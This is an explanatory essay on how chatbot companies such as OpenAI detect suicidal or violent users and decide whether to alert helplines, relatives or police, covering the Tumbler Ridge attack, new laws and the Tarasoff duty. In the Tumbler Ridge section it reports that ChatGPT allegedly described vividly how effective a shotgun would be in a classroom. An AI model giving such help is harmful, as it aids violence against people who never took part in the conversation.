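Companies face the same trade-off on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 1.5 million per billion, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates may change a lot.

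Because these users are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag other people. A detector that caught every user who showed these signs but also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise nearly seven false alarms for each correct one. OpenAI accepts some false alarms for this reason and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

Clinicians also disagree about what a chatbot should say once it has recognised the danger. When OpenAI asked them to judge replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. They still found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide.

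### Helplines, relatives and police

The mildest response is to tell users where to find help. ChatGPT shows local crisis lines, encourages people to contact someone they trust and, in the most serious cases, directs them to emergency services.

OpenAI may also alert someone who knows the user. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notification if automated systems and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a trusted contact, who must first accept the role. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and any notification says that self-harm came up but includes none of the chat.

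OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. That may be quick enough for someone who has felt worse for weeks, but an opioid overdose can stop a person's breathing within minutes. If a user says a friend collapsed ten minutes ago, only the chatbot's reply can come in time. The chatbot should tell the user to call an ambulance and give naloxone if they have it, and ask any questions about the delay later.

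The police are the last resort for threats against others. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context and escalate the most worrying cases. The company notifies police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In 2025 it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

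### The Tumbler Ridge attack

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent intentions. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it without telling the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees had debated what to do about the account, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard.

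OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a case can qualify for referral even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police, so the old threshold was too high by the company's own later standard. Global News repeatedly asked OpenAI when it had changed the criteria, but the company didn't answer.

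The ban achieved little because the attacker used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. Seek Your Sounds reports that, according to the provincial government, OpenAI attended a prearranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting without mentioning its concerns, then asked a day later how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

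British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province's central allegation is that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that the cases should be heard in British Columbia.

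The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) described an article about the attacker's alleged chats. In one chat, ChatGPT reportedly gave a vivid description of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If the article is accurate, the chatbot's replies were also a failure, and calling the police would have only partly made up for them.

O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In March, Solomon said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also agreed to recheck previously flagged cases under the new criteria. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Such a review could show how many similar cases went unreported to police under the old threshold, and how many of the users involved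 later hurt someone.

### What the law requires

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires companion apps to detect suicidal remarks and refer users to crisis services. Neither law requires a company to alert a relative or the police. China's December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI would go further by requiring a person to take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide.

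Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June (DLA Piper, 2026), covers threats to others as well. Section 51 of the text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot to "immediately interrupt" the conversation if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at the time and staffed by people.

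This gives users something better than a phone number that nobody answers. But a chatbot that has to interrupt immediately has little chance to ask whether "I'm going to kill my sister" is a line from a thriller. A suicidal user may also take the interruption as a refusal to listen, especially if the chatbot doesn't return to the conversation afterwards. Many countries have suicide helplines, but it is much less clear whom a would-be attacker should call.

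The bill doesn't require chatbot companies to tell the police, but it does require social media services to disclose any criteria they have for doing so and how often they do it. The new regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Parliament had not passed the bill as of 19 November, when The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported that witnesses were urging MPs to pass it. British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI to account, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

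### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced this problem for much longer. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later he killed her.

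In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the court wrote. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about the threat. Some other states permit therapists to break confidentiality but don't require it.

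The duty comes from the special relationship between therapist and patient, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot company has such a relationship with its users. A therapist knows the patient, has training in assessing danger and can ask to see him tomorrow. A company may not know a user's real name or town. But it may have months of conversations to read, and users may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a therapist.

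OpenAI's current criteria are in one way broader than the Californian duty, because a user can meet them without discussing a target. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker identified no victim, a therapist in California might not have had a duty to warn anyone either. The Tarasoff case is also a reason to be cautious about the province's claim that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, because Poddar's psychologist called the police and the killing still happened.

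### Who is safe to call

Advice to call the police assumes that the police will help. Witnesses to overdoses in Ohio and elsewhere often expected an arrest, and a migrant without papers may expect deportation. Calling can also endanger the person in crisis. About one in five people in the Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States since 2015 had a known mental illness. A chatbot should still strongly urge the user to call an ambulance when someone has stopped breathing, but it can also tell the user what to say to the dispatcher and whether local law protects people who call about an overdose. For a user who is suicidal but in no immediate danger, a helpline or a friend is often a safer first call than the police.

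The World Health Organization found in 2023 that attempting suicide was still a crime in at least 23 countries. In those countries, a report meant to save a user could lead to prosecution, and a hospital may involve the police. OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police makes particular sense there. But a chatbot that routinely tells suicidal users to contact the emergency services could expose them to the same danger unless it knows the local law. O'Leary promised local helplines "when a user's location is known", but a chatbot doesn't always have that information.

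In many communities, people turn to their family long before they would call a stranger on a helpline. A trusted contact suits these communities because the user can choose an aunt or an older brother. Alerts to parents don't offer that choice. Suppose the gay man whose town condemns him were 16, and his parents received a notification that he might be in acute distress. They would not see the chat, but they would probably ask what was wrong, and he could lose his home if he answered truthfully. A chatbot can reduce this risk by asking, "Who could you be with tonight, and would you be safe with them?" The question works in most cultures because the user supplies the local knowledge.

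### Privacy and reporting

People tell chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts partly because they believe nobody else will find out. A man who is afraid of hurting his wife may never have told anyone. If he expects the chatbot to report him, he may stop talking before it can persuade him to see a doctor or stay somewhere else. Therapy provides some evidence of this problem. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states that introduced duties to warn at different times and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. One study of homicide rates can't show which, but it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always saves lives.

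Reporting also requires surveillance, because a company has to look for threats before it can report them. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) names freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* objects that the bill would make chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police. Companies are likely to report too many people if they face large fines for doing too little and none for doing too much.

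The strongest argument for reporting is that the possible victims took no part in the conversation. The pupils in Tumbler Ridge never agreed to let OpenAI weigh their safety against a user's privacy. The privacy argument is also much weaker once employees have read the messages. The remaining question is whether the danger justifies a visit from the police. Banning a user who seems likely to attack someone, without telling anyone, is hard to defend because it ends a conversation that might have calmed the user and leaves potential victims no safer.

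Large-scale reporting is feasible. American companies already have to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation in the first half of 2026. But an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent remark may be a fantasy, a joke or part of a story. A duty to report every threat would probably overwhelm the police with harmless cases. A narrower duty is easier to justify, such as reporting only when trained reviewers believe a user is likely to attack someone, even if they don't know when.

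Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that companies should disclose more about their decisions instead of reporting more users. Disclosure wouldn't have protected anyone in Tumbler Ridge, but it would help settle where the reporting threshold belongs. The public learned about this account because its owner killed people, and it hears nothing about flagged users who never hurt anyone. A company could publish how many people it refers to the police each year and how many of those referrals turn out to be groundless, without naming anyone.
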